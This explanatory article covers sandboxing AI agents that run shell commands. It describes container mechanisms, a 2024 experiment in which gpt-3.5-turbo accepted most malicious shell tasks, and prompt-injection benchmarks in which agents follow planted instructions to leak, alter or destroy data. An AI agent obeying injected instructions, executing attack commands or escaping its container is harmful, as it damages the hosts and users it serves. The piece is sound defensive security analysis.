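# Sandboxing AI agents that run shell commands: full access versus constrained containers

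## Agents that run shell commands, containers, and three kinds of harm

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, a tool carries them out, and the results go back to the model. Many agents have a shell among their tools. A shell is a text interface through which people and programs give commands to an operating system. It is about the most general tool an agent can have, because it lets the agent install software, edit or delete files, stop other programs and send data over a network. Sandboxing an agent means running its commands in an environment with access to only part of the computer's resources, most often a container. If the model issues a harmful command, what determines whether it harms the host, meaning the computer on which the command or its container runs?

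What a shell command can do depends on the permissions of the process that runs it and on what that process can reach. The model's training and the wording of its instructions affect which commands it issues, but they don't limit what a command can do once issued.

### From a request to a running command

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such agents share. It starts from the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In its example, a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. With a shell as the tool, the loop goes like this.

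1. A request arrives. The runtime, meaning the ordinary program code around the model, puts together the text that the model will receive: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, earlier messages, stored notes and the request itself.
2. The model produces output. If the output contains a tool call, it names a tool and supplies arguments, and for a shell the argument is a line of commands. Nothing has happened to the computer yet. The command is a string of characters.
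3. The runtime picks the call out of the output and starts a shell with that line. Here the text becomes an action.
4. The shell finishes, and the runtime adds whatever it printed, error messages included, to the list of messages. The longer list goes back to the model for the next output. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the runtime reaches its limit of steps.

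Alignment training, by which developers try to make a model follow human values and intentions and refuse harmful requests, works at step 2 and can make harmful lines rarer. A container works at step 3, on whatever lines come through. Some agents also have a gate between the two. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, permission rules decide whether a tool call runs, stops or waits for a person's approval. In the default mode, a command that the program recognises as removing the working folder always waits for approval. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* calls this "a permission gate, not a sandbox". The gate can hold back a dangerous command only if it identifies it. Rules in the agent's standing instructions are weaker still. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model enforces them, so later text in the conversation can override them.

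If a developer starts an agent from a personal account, the shell at step 3 runs with that developer's permissions. On Linux, every running program is a process, and every process carries the identifiers of a user and of one or more groups. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks these identifiers when the process tries to open a file or send a signal to another process. According to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, part of the system's reference manual, a new process receives copies of its parent's identifiers. The kernel has no separate category for commands that a language model wrote, so the agent can read and delete whatever the developer can. On an operations team's machine, this may include the cloud credentials, login keys and access to infrastructure behind live services that the University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* mentions.

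An agent whose commands run like this, with no isolation from the host, has full access. What it can do depends on the account it runs under. An ordinary account usually can't overwrite the system's files, but it can ruin its owner's. A process running as root, the administrator account, bypasses the kernel's permission checks altogether. Some ordinary accounts can also run a single command as root, and an agent that runs under such an account may be able to do the same.

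### How a container restricts a process

A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have their own limited view of files, processes and network. To open a file, start another program or send data, a program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. A container is in effect a set of rules that the kernel applies to the requests of certain processes, rather than a smaller computer inside the host. The rules come from several separate mechanisms, and whoever starts the container can tighten or loosen most of them individually, so you can't tell much about how restricted an agent is just from knowing that it runs in a container.

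Namespaces control what a process can see. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as a wrapper around a system-wide resource that makes the processes inside appear to have their own copy of it. Linux has eight types, including one each for the file tree, the list of processes and the network. Inside a container, a command that deletes every file it can find will therefore delete the container's files, and a command that stops every process will stop the container's processes. Another type covers user IDs. It can map root inside the container to an account without special powers outside, which limits the damage if a process gets out. Docker, one of the most common container tools, supports this mapping but leaves it off by default.

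Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a process can use, and how many further processes it can start. With limits set, they would stop a command from starting endless copies of itself or filling the memory until the host stalls. Docker notes that they don't keep one container from accessing another's data. According to Docker's *Resource constraints*, containers have no limits by default, so a new container can use as much of the host's resources as the kernel's scheduler allows.

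Linux capabilities are separate units of root's privileges, each of which a process can hold or lack. Before version 2.2, the kernel distinguished only between root and everyone else. Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists separate capabilities for restarting the machine, loading new code into the kernel, changing the firewall, and ignoring file permissions. The division is meant to leave a compromised program with less power to do damage than it would have as root. A process can therefore be root inside its container and still be unable to restart the host, because it lacks that capability. But capabilities vary greatly in scope. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that *capabilities(7)* says it could be called "the new root", and a container that keeps it has kept much of the power the division was supposed to remove.

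System-call filters limit which requests a process may make to the kernel. The filter checks each call's number and arguments, then allows the call, returns an error or kills the process. Any program that the process starts inherits the filter. Docker's standard filter blocks about 44 calls, by Anthropic's count. Filters mainly help prevent escapes. The container shares the host's kernel, so a bug in a rarely used part of the kernel could provide a way out, and the filter blocks access to parts that the task doesn't need. Filters do little to prevent plain destruction, because wanted and unwanted deletions use the same call. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." Many Linux systems add a policy module, AppArmor or SELinux, with rules about which files and other resources a given program may access.

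An agent confined by all of this would be safe but nearly useless, because the files it should work on are on the host. The usual remedy is to mount a host folder so that it appears inside the container. Processes in the container can write to a mounted folder by default, and Docker's *Bind mounts* includes a warning that they can create, change or delete important system files on the host this way. The earlier delete-everything command would destroy the project but leave the rest of the host intact. A read-only mount prevents that, but the agent can still read the folder, and Anthropic lists many secrets often found in code folders, including passwords in settings files, cloud access keys and private certificates. At the extreme, an operator can have Docker mount the host's entire file tree. Processes inside can then alter the host's files freely unless the mount is read-only or another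 setting, such as an ordinary user account, limits what the container may write.

Network rules limit where an agent can send data. A container has its own network connection, but by default it can reach other containers and the outside world, so it doesn't stop a command from sending a file to a stranger. An operator can cut off the network entirely or force all traffic through a proxy, a relay outside the container that passes on requests only to listed addresses. Anthropic recommends that the proxy also hold the agent's passwords and keys and add them to outgoing requests, so that the agent can use a service without having its key. The operator needs to choose the listed addresses carefully because the agent can send data to any of them, including, for example, a public code-hosting site where anyone can open an account.

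### Full access, privileged, constrained

These settings combine into a scale, and three points on it recur in the research on agents. Full access is at one end. A constrained container, as it may be called, is near the other end and has only the files, permissions, network access and resources that its task needs. A 2024 experiment with an agent named BashAgent compared those two. The privileged container is between them, much closer to full access than one might expect from its name.

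| | Full access | Privileged container | Constrained container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in view | The host's | Its own, plus mounted folders | Its own, with system files read-only, plus a few mounted folders |
| User | Whoever started the agent | Root, unless someone sets another | An ordinary user |
| Administrator powers | Those of that user | All | None, or the one the task needs |
| System-call filter | None | Off | On |
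| Memory and processor | No container limit | No limit, unless someone sets one | Limited |
| Network | The host's | Usually open | Off, or a short list of addresses |

Privileged containers have a respectable origin. Red Hat's *Introducing a super privileged container concept* (2014) explains the need: administrators wanted to ship even their debugging, monitoring and management tools as containers, and tools of that sort have to reach into the host. The first thing one usually had to do to get them working was to turn the security down or off. A single option does it. In the documentation of Podman, another container tool, the option disables the dropping of capabilities, the limits on devices, the read-only mounts, the AppArmor or SELinux rules and the system-call filter. Kubernetes' *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers* adds that the setting overrides a filter even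 where the operator has specified one, and that the container receives every capability, including those it has no use for. (Kubernetes is a system for running containers across many machines.)

Podman's list does not include the namespaces, so a privileged container still has its own file tree and its own list of processes, and a clumsy deletion would still land on the container's files. But the protections that kept the processes inside from changing that arrangement are gone. A process that holds all of the administrator's powers and can use the host's devices directly can reach past its own restricted view without a kernel bug. A privileged container therefore offers some protection from accidents but next to none from a command, or a series of commands, aimed at the host. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* similarly describes "privileged", the unrestricted level of its three policies,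 as one that "allows for known privilege escalations".

Two experiments described as using a "privileged container" may have exposed very different things, because the container's power depends on how it is run. Podman lets an ordinary user start containers without root access, and a privileged container started this way can never have more power than that user's account. Docker Desktop runs all containers inside a Linux virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. A privileged container there has elevated powers over the virtual machine and any folders the user has shared with it, but not over the laptop as a whole.

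The Kubernetes "restricted" policy is a fair guide to the minimum for a constrained container. Processes must run as an ordinary user and can't gain further privileges, a system-call filter must be on, and the container must drop all capabilities and may add back only the one that lets a program listen on low-numbered network ports. The policy has no rule on memory, outgoing traffic or making system files read-only. Anthropic's sample configuration covers all three. System files are read-only, temporary folders vanish when the container stops, the network is off except for a channel to the proxy, and the container may use up to two gigabytes of memory, two processors and a hundred processes. A default container, started with no special options, falls somewhere between full access and these constrained setups. It lacks most of root's powers and has a system-call filter, but it has an open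 network and no resource limits. Anthropic's comparison of isolation technologies lists the strength of containers as "Setup dependent", which seems right.

The Kubernetes project says its restricted policy sacrifices some compatibility. An agent that can't install a system package or download a library will fail at tasks that need them. This creates the temptation Red Hat described in 2014, to loosen the settings until things work.

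Even a well-constrained container shares its kernel with the host, so one serious kernel bug may be enough for an escape. gVisor, a software layer, reduces this risk by intercepting a container's system calls and handling most of them itself, so few reach the host's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so code inside it would have to break through virtualisation enforced by the processor to reach the host. By Anthropic's figures, gVisor barely slows pure computation but can slow programs that open and close many files by a factor of 10 to 200, while Firecracker, a microVM program, can start a machine in under an eighth of a second.

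### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security usually classifies harm, from a leaked password to a frozen machine, by which of three properties it violates: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that data are not disclosed to people who should not have them. A neighbour who steams open a bank letter and reseals it has broken confidentiality, even though the letter arrives intact. Integrity means that nobody alters data wrongly. It fails if a clerk types 1,000 on an invoice instead of 100, whether deliberately or by mistake. Availability means that systems stay usable. A cash machine that is out of order lacks availability, even if the customer's balance is correct and no stranger has seen it.

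An agent with a shell can violate confidentiality by sending a file of passwords to an outside address, integrity by rewriting a program's settings, and availability by using up all the memory. Some commands harm more than one property. Deleting a database destroys data that should have been kept and takes down whatever depends on it. The container's mechanisms don't protect all three properties equally, since resource limits, for instance, protect availability but not confidentiality.

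In what follows, an attack command is a command that would damage one of these properties if it ran with enough permission. The same command counts as an attack whether it runs on an unprotected server or fails with an error message in a container. How often a model writes attack commands and how often those commands damage a host are therefore separate measurements, and changing the container can change the second without changing the first.

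### Where harmful commands come from

The obvious source of harm is a malicious user, who asks the agent outright for something destructive or disguises the request. This user can also be an employee. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a design for securing agents that manage Kubernetes systems, includes the case of an employee with few privileges who is allowed to give the agent tasks and tries to use it to do things the employee's own account forbids. This works when the agent's account has more privileges than the employee's, as it often will if the agent serves many people.

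An attacker can use prompt injection without having access to the agent. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them, even if the user asked for something harmless. This exploits step 4 of the loop, where the results of one command become part of the text from which the model produces the next. Anthropic gives the example of a code project whose file of introductory notes contains unusual instructions. Podala Narasimha describes an attacker who controls a program and writes a line in its log. When the agent reads the log to diagnose a fault, that line leads it to delete a service.

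The remaining source of harm is a mistake by the model, with no attacker involved. The model may misread the task, invent a folder name, or run a legitimate command with a disastrous argument, such as setting the number of running copies of a live service to zero. Loops can turn small errors into large ones. For example, an agent that repeatedly restarts a service to fix a recurring fault may reduce availability more than the original fault did.

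Training a model to refuse helps more with some of these harms than others. It is most likely to work when a user openly asks for something harmful. An injected instruction may not look like a request from anyone, and Pirch and colleagues judge from the volume of published attacks that making models resistant to manipulation "seems infeasible in the foreseeable future". With a mistake, there may be nothing for the model to refuse, because the command looks like part of the job. The kernel's checks apply to a command in the same way whether it results from a criminal's request, a poisoned log file or a simple error.

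That indifference also means that a container blocks harmless commands that need more than it grants and lets through harmful ones that stay within the grant. An agent that may write to a project folder can fill it with faulty code, and the Cambridge guide notes that isolation from the host does not reveal whether the code is fit to use. A container therefore does not replace a well-behaved model, but the recent security literature argues that security should not depend on the model behaving well. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an ordinary user of an operating system, who may fall for a trick and whose mistakes the system should survive. Podala Narasimha goes further and designs every control on the assumption that an attacker already directs everything the agent does, under the principle that "the model is not a security boundary". These are arguments from design. Podala Narasimha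 reports no measured rates of successful attack, and experiments are needed to determine how much harm a container prevents when a real model writes the commands.

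## The 2024 experiment: the same agent with full access and in a container

In June 2024, He, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described one of the early experiments of this kind in *Security of AI Agents*. They gave a language model a shell and 95 malicious tasks, and built two variants of the agent, one with full access and one inside a Docker container. With full access, 76 of the 95 tasks ended in a successful attack, while they report that none did in the container.

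The container test takes up one paragraph and one table in the paper, which mostly surveys ways agents can go wrong, such as mixing up different users' sessions or memorising private data. He et al. presented the work at a workshop on responsible AI engineering in April 2025. The table shows separately how often the model wrote an attack command and how often the command worked.

### The attacker, the agent and the tasks

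A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what the defender can take for granted. In this experiment, the attacker is a user who can reach the server and its tools only through the agent's interface. The user may send adversarial prompts or supply bad data that later ends up in the model's training. He and colleagues also assume that the user can break the model's alignment training by interacting with it. For the defender, they assume that the server is secure and that the programs the agent runs have no flaws that let an outsider run code. These last two assumptions rule out an escape from the container through a software bug, so the experiment tests whether the container's rules stop harmful commands when the rules work as designed.

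He et al. also discuss prompt injection and mistakes by the model. In the experiment, however, the harmful intent is in the user's prompt, so the results provide little direct evidence about either.

The agent, BashAgent, has a single tool, Bash, the usual shell on Linux systems. Both variants of BashAgent use gpt-3.5-turbo, from the family of OpenAI models behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI had aligned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of sample answers to train a model to give answers they approve of.

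The researchers built their tasks on an existing test suite. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had tested 27 language models as agents in eight settings, one of which was a Linux system. The 144 Linux test problems are ordinary administrative work, such as counting the files in a folder or making a set of files read-only. Each comes with an instruction in plain language, a container, scripts that set up files or users where needed, and a list of checking scripts. The model gets a shell and, by default, eight turns. The checking scripts examine its answer or the state of the system, and the model passes only if all of them finish without an error.

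He and colleagues used this framework but collected and designed their own 95 security tasks: 25 on confidentiality, 35 on integrity and 35 on availability. That is a decent number. *AgentBay* (2025), a later comparison of an unprotected Linux environment with a sandbox, used only two types of attack. But the researchers don't explain how they chose the tasks, how many are variations on one idea, or who or what judged whether a line from the model counted as an attack.

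It isn't entirely clear what "full access" meant. He and colleagues write that the attack commands could run "in an unprotected environment" and left "the host system extremely vulnerable", which suggests a machine with no isolation, but they don't describe the machine or the account under which the agent ran. For the sandbox and evaluation code, the group's code page, SecurityLab-UCD's *ai-agent-security* (2024), refers readers to a modified copy of AgentBench. That framework, built by Liu and colleagues, already runs the shell inside a Docker container, so an agent built on it would ordinarily start out in one. Even a default container takes away most of root's powers, so if the full-access variant ran in one, its 76 successes may understate what the same commands would do to a bare host.

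### Acceptance and execution

This table gives the counts that He and colleagues published for the full-access variant. Acceptance is the share of tasks for which the model wrote an attack command. Execution is the share of those commands that ran and caused damage.

| Property attacked | Tasks | Attack commands generated | Executed successfully | Acceptance | Execution, given acceptance | Attack success rate |
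|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 25 | 25 | 24 | 100% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Integrity | 35 | 35 | 30 | 100% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Availability | 35 | 30 | 22 | 85.7% | 73.3% | 62.9% |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 76 | 94.7% | 84.4% | 80.0% |

The attack success rate is the product of the two shares:

attack success rate = acceptance × execution given acceptance = 90/95 × 76/90 = 76/95 = 80%

The 90 cancels out, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are and however models or containers behave. It separates the 19 tasks that did not end in a successful attack into 5 in which the model produced no attack command and 14 in which it produced one that failed.

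The model accepted every confidentiality and integrity task, but one confidentiality command and five integrity commands failed. The other 13 unsuccessful tasks were in availability, where 8 commands failed and the model wrote no attack command for 5 tasks, the only such cases in the experiment.

If those five had fallen at random among the 95 tasks, the chance of all of them landing in availability would be about 0.6%, so something about these tasks probably made a difference. Perhaps the model identified them as harmful more often. But He and colleagues don't describe the five outputs, and they might have recorded a muddled answer with no usable command in the same way as a refusal. Tasks with similar wording would also tend to fail together, which makes the 0.6% weaker evidence than it looks. Refusal can explain only part of the low score for availability. If the model had accepted all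 35 tasks and its commands had worked at the same rate as before, the attack success rate would have been 73%, still the lowest of the three.

The researchers don't explain the 14 failed commands. With full access, a command can fail because the model got the syntax wrong, the machine lacks a program, or the account lacks permission. The first two are not reliable safeguards, since a more capable model would make fewer syntax errors and could work around a missing program.

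The 27 models averaged a success rate of only about 11% on Liu and colleagues' ordinary Linux problems, though many of the models were small and weak. BashAgent's 80% was probably so much higher partly because the attack tasks were easier. Liu and colleagues had people choose challenging problems, whereas one short line in a shell is often enough to do damage.

The 80% also depends on the mix of tasks. Weighting the three properties equally would raise it only to 81.5%, but a test made up entirely of confidentiality tasks would have given 96%. The 80% is therefore a result for this list of tasks, not the general rate at which gpt-3.5-turbo carries out attacks when given a shell.

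### What the container changes

A container affects the execution factor. If the model in the container still writes an attack command for 94.7% of the tasks but none of the commands works, the product of the two factors is zero, even though the model is no less likely to attempt an attack.

Training alone can achieve a low attack success rate only if the model accepts far fewer tasks. With execution at 84.4%, a model that accepted half as many tasks would still have an attack success rate of 40%. To reach 4%, the model would have to write attack commands for fewer than one task in twenty.

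In a real agent the two factors aren't fully separate, because an error message from the container may lead the model to give up or try something else. An agent whose first attack command fails in the container could even write more attack commands than an agent with full access whose first one works. He and colleagues give no acceptance figure for the constrained variant, so readers can't check whether acceptance stayed near 90 of 95.

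The paper gives no table for the container variant. It reports in one sentence that, with "appropriate sandbox configurations", the agent "successfully defended against all the LLM-generated attacks". The researchers might have rerun all 95 tasks and collected new output from the model, or they might have run the 90 existing commands in the container.

It is also unclear what they counted as a defence. In a caption, they write that a sandbox could limit the effects of dangerous actions to "a small and controlled portion of the system". By that standard, a defence would count as successful even if a command deleted every file in the container, as long as the host was unharmed. That is reasonable if the container held nothing of value, but it may not be if the container held the user's project.

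He and colleagues also don't report the user account, capabilities, system-call filter, mounted folders, network rules or size of any limit for BashAgent's container. They describe sandboxes only in general terms, as restricting processor time, memory and storage and confining the agent to part of the file system. For remote services, they propose lists of allowed and forbidden resources and limits on the rate of requests.

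Such an account can be short. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks used to score agents, includes a five-line checklist for sandbox permissions. The checklist covers many of these settings, as well as whether the agent can reach the channel through which programs control Docker. Its last line recommends auditing these permissions for each task instead of applying one permissive default to a whole benchmark.

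Without those details, readers can't tell which setting stopped which attack. A memory limit might have stopped some of the attacks on availability, and a closed network might have stopped some of the leaks. Docker applies neither by default, so a default container could give much less protection than the one in the paper.

BashAgent was also easy to contain because its only tool was the shell. Pirch and colleagues warn that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection if some part of the agent can start an unrestricted shell, use helper tools outside the sandbox or communicate through an unfiltered channel. Many agents have a browser, an email account or a database connection as well as a shell, and a container around the shell does not restrict those.

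### Useful work

In this experiment, He and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent could still do its job inside the container. They would need to measure this to show that the container is a good defence, because a container that blocked every command would also have defended against every attack.

The researchers did make that kind of comparison in the same paper for another proposed defence, which encrypts private data before the model receives them. They gave agents 100 randomly generated tasks of each kind, with and without encryption. For picking out parts of a social security number, both models they tried succeeded 38% of the time with encryption and 40% without. For adding and multiplying encrypted numbers, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 85% with encryption and 99% without. The researchers call the difference small, but an operator would want to know about a loss of 14 percentage points,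 and they found it only because they ran the agent both ways.

The same check would have been easy to run for the container, since AgentBench already has 144 ordinary problems with scripts to mark them. If both variants had solved about the same number, the case for the container would have been much stronger. If the constrained variant had solved far fewer, readers would have learned how much the protection limits ordinary work. Without that check, the result is compatible with any effect on the agent's usefulness, from none at all to making it useless.

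### What zero successes can establish

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that each attack has the same unknown chance *p* of getting through the container and that the attempts are independent. Then the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run of *n* failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

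The value of *n* should be at most 76. The other 14 attack commands failed even with full access, so their failure in a container is not evidence that the container blocked them. With *n* = 76, the bound is 3.9%. The approximation 3/*n* is easier to remember and gives nearly the same answer. The bounds for the separate properties are looser, at about 12% for confidentiality, 10% for integrity and 13% for availability, because each had fewer attempts.

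A 4% success rate for attacks would be worrying in an agent used daily. If the true rate were 1%, all 76 attempts would still fail about 47% of the time, so a container with that flaw could easily look perfect in an experiment of this size. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect about ten successes.

The 4% bound holds only under the two assumptions, and containers don't fit them well. The same command under the same rules will usually have the same result, and a rule that stops one attempt to read a protected file stops other attempts of the same kind. The 76 commands may therefore amount to far fewer than 76 separate tests. If they used only ten distinct methods, the bound would be about 26%.

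The calculation also covers only attacks produced by giving this list of tasks to gpt-3.5-turbo. The list isn't a random sample of what malicious users ask for, and the model's output isn't a sample of what other models would write. A more capable model might spend many turns looking for a mistake in the container's settings, and blocking 76 commands from an older model is weak evidence that the container would stop it. A different container would also need its own test.

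Another problem with the word "appropriate" is that He and colleagues' description doesn't make clear whether they fixed the settings before running the attacks or adjusted them until every attack failed. Zero successes is a test result only if they fixed the settings first. Otherwise, they stopped because they had reached zero, and the bound means nothing.

The main reason to believe the finding anyway is that the kernel applies a container's rules the same way whichever model wrote the command. That reasoning, unlike the 4% figure, also applies to other models and tasks, as long as the container's settings are right and the kernel has no exploitable bug.

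### Whether alignment training can be enough

From these results, He and colleagues draw the broad conclusion that "alignment training will not be enough to secure AI agents" and that limits on access to local resources are "necessary for complete security". Their evidence is that gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had aligned with human values, still accepted 90 of 95 malicious tasks.

This is strong evidence that gpt-3.5-turbo's refusals gave almost no protection when it had a shell, and the researchers mention no special trick to get around them. But results from one model don't establish what training in general can achieve. OpenAI had trained this model for conversation, and the same methods, or better ones, might produce a later model that refuses far more often. Only tests of later models can settle whether they do.

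The project's code page suggests that refusal in models of this period depended a good deal on vocabulary. For another of its demonstrations, an agent that handles encrypted social security numbers, SecurityLab-UCD advises users to write "number" instead of "social security number" "to avoid triggering alignment". So an OpenAI model could refuse a harmless, even protective, request because of a phrase in it, while BashAgent's model complied with nearly every request to attack a computer. This looks more like a fault in how developers had trained these models than a limit on what training can do.

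The design of the experiment doesn't support the general claim either. Both variants used the same model, so the comparison can show the effect of adding a container but not the effect of better training. A direct test would need at least two models, one that seldom refuses and one that often does, each run with full access and in the container. "Necessary" is an even stronger claim. Supporting it by experiment would require testing other controls, such as a person who approves each command, and finding that they fail.

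The paper's threat model offers a better argument for the conclusion, one that doesn't depend on the 90 of 95 figure. He and colleagues assume from the start that an attacker can break a model's alignment training by interacting with it. If that is true, training can't be the only defence, however often the model refuses a plain request. The argument therefore depends on that assumption, which someone who expects future training to withstand determined attackers will reject. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, because the researchers report no attempt to break the model's training and had little need to make one.

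It would also be enough to assume that training can make a model accept malicious requests very rarely, but not never. If a model wrote an attack command for one malicious request in a thousand, a user who sent a thousand of them would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one attack command, if the requests were independent. With full access, most of those commands would probably work. An operator who can't limit the number of attempts therefore has good reason to limit what a successful one can reach, even with a much better model than gpt-3.5-turbo.

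An attacker who can make a thousand attempts against the model can also make as many against the container's settings. The 76 blocked commands are too few to rule out a gap that would let one attempt in a hundred through.

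## What confidentiality, integrity and availability scores measure

He et al. sorted BashAgent's successful attacks by confidentiality, integrity and availability but don't describe how they checked for damage. Later researchers have described their checks in more detail, but these checks differ so much that the same agent in the same container could score high on one test and low on another.

### From a property to a check

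To score an agent, an evaluator has to define an observable event for each property. Integrity is the easiest, because a program can compare a file before and after the run. Availability is harder because a system can be partly usable, so evaluators choose a stand-in such as a stopped service. Confidentiality is the hardest. A file looks the same after someone has read it, so evaluators usually require the agent to leave a copy somewhere.

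Benchmarks differ on where a copied file must end up to count as a disclosure. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used doctored images on web pages to steer agents into running harmful commands. It set five goals for each property, each with a check on the machine's final state. A disclosure counts once the agent has copied a private key into another folder on the same machine. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) requires the file to reach the attacker through a chat message, a shared folder or a forum post. In a container with no network, an agent could still meet the first criterion if the key was in a mounted folder, but it could never meet the second.

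The benchmark in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes a simulated version of Google's mail, calendar and file services, so evaluators can measure outbound leaks without real network traffic. The check still needs a rule about who may see which data. He and colleagues describe a leak with no attacker, in which the model gets a file name slightly wrong and sends a sensitive file to the person the user named, who has no right to see it. A check that looks only for messages to an attacker would miss this leak.

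The checker may be a program, a language model or a person. Liao and colleagues use programs to decide whether an attack succeeded, because the planted instructions can also mislead a language model that reads the record of a run. But a failed attempt may leave no trace on the machine, so they use a language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the agent tried. Their attempt rates, unlike their success rates, could therefore be wrong because the planted instructions misled the judge. *SIR* (2026), which reuses 50 of their cases, also uses a program as the judge, but counts an attack as successful only if the agent also keeps working on the user's task.

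The stage of the attack that an evaluator scores matters even more. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) distinguishes among changes in the model's response, changes in the agent's plan or actions, and verified changes to the system. In 600 *AgentHijack* runs, the model's output contained the full harmful command 84.5% of the time. The agent software accepted it as an action in 47.0% of runs, and the machine ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%. One of the five models produced the command every time but never caused the damage. An evaluator who scored only the model's text would therefore see little or no benefit from a container.

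### Three acts in two conditions

Suppose somebody asks an agent to draw charts from a folder of sales figures. By mistake, or because someone has tricked it, the agent sends a stranger a private diary stored on the same computer, changes the system's time zone, and fills the disk with copies of one chart.

| Act | Property | Full access | What limits it in a constrained container | What remains exposed |
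|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the diary and sends it out | Confidentiality | Works if the account can read the diary | The diary is absent from the container's file tree; the network is off or restricted to listed addresses | Files in mounted folders, and any keys given to the agent; an allowed connection can carry them out |
| Changes the time zone | Integrity | Works if the account has administrator powers | Separate, read-only system files; an ordinary user without administrator powers | Everything in a writable mounted folder, including scripts that the user may later run on the host |
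| Fills the disk | Availability | Works up to the account's storage limit, if it has one | A size limit on every place the agent can write; a time limit | Any writable folder without a size limit; with no resource limits at all, the host's disk, memory and processor |

The sales figures are still exposed in the container because the agent needs to read them. If the folder is writable, the agent can also change them, and a check of only the diary and the time zone would record a perfect defence even if the quarterly results were wrong. If the permitted addresses include a file-sharing service, the agent can also upload the figures there.

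*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) puts the limits on its sandbox into four conditions. Let *P* be a process and everything it starts, *W* the working folder, *R* a set of read-only paths and *T* a time limit. Then:

writes(*P*) ⊆ *W*, reads(*P*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *R*, network(*P*) = ∅, time(*P*) ≤ *T*

The first condition protects the integrity of everything outside *W*. The second and third protect confidentiality, and the fourth stops a job from running forever. None of them limits disk space or memory, so a fast enough process could satisfy all four and still fill the disk.

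*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports that, with no attacker involved, the smallest model in a preliminary run entered a loop and filled the writable disk. The researchers then restricted how much a run can write to the host. System files are read-only, two temporary folders hold at most 8 and 2 gigabytes, and the agent can otherwise write only to the task folder.

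A size limit on each file doesn't cap a program's total disk use. *GlucoAgent* (2026), a system that forecasts blood glucose, runs each program in a sandbox with one read-only case file, a private working folder, 512 mebibytes of memory and no access to the network, credentials or the user's home folder. A program may write at most one mebibyte to any one file, but this doesn't restrict the number of files, so the eight-second time limit probably does more to protect the disk.

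An evaluator also has to decide whether to check for damage in the container or on the host. If the container's system files are writable, the agent can change the container's time zone without changing the host's. A checking program would then report a successful attack if it ran in the container, but not if it ran on the host. Both results are correct, but only the check on the host shows whether the host was harmed.

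### RedTeamCUA's results by property

RedTeamCUA sorts its attacks by the three properties. Liao and colleagues wrote 24 harmful goals: 5 for confidentiality, 14 for integrity and 5 for availability. They paired each with nine ordinary tasks, such as installing a package or downloading a dataset, and worded both the user's request and the planted instruction in two ways:

24 × 9 × 2 × 2 = 864 tests

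Unlike the 2024 experiment, these tests involve prompt injection. The user is innocent, and the attacker puts instructions in a forum comment, chat message or shared document that the agent reads for its task. The agents use a Linux desktop with a mouse and keyboard and can open a terminal. The desktop runs in a virtual machine, which protects the researchers' own computers, but nothing inside it restricts the agent as a constrained container would. The results are therefore closest to full access on a disposable host.

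In the main tests, the agent starts on the page with the planted text and has ten steps. Liao and colleagues run each test three times and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds. They publish separate percentages for three websites. The table combines these, weighted by the number of tests inferred from the percentages, a little over 830 of the 864. Each cell gives the success rate, then the attempt rate.

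| Agent | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% / 87% | 92% / 96% | 51% / 88% | 66% / 92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 9% / 62% | 57% / 65% | 38% / 65% | 43% / 64% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 7% / 48% | 40% / 46% | 29% / 53% | 31% / 48% |
| Operator, with its safety checks | 1% / 12% | 10% / 14% | 7% / 16% | 8% / 14% |

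Operator was OpenAI's computer-use agent. It could stop to ask for approval or to warn of an injection, and Liao and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if Operator did either in time.

Each agent attempted the three kinds of harm at fairly similar rates but succeeded far more often at integrity goals than at confidentiality goals, so most of the difference in success arises after the agent starts to comply. Liao and colleagues attribute it to difficulty, since deleting a file takes one simple action, while a disclosure requires finding the file, copying its contents and posting them on a website. All the successful disclosures went through the chat service, where sending text is easy, and none went through the forum or the document-sharing site. The ten-step limit may also have cut some disclosures short.

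A confidentiality score of 10% is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o protects secrets. BashAgent, which had a shell, did best at confidentiality attacks in 2024, at 96%. The tools available to the agent and the definition of a disclosure could easily explain that reversal.

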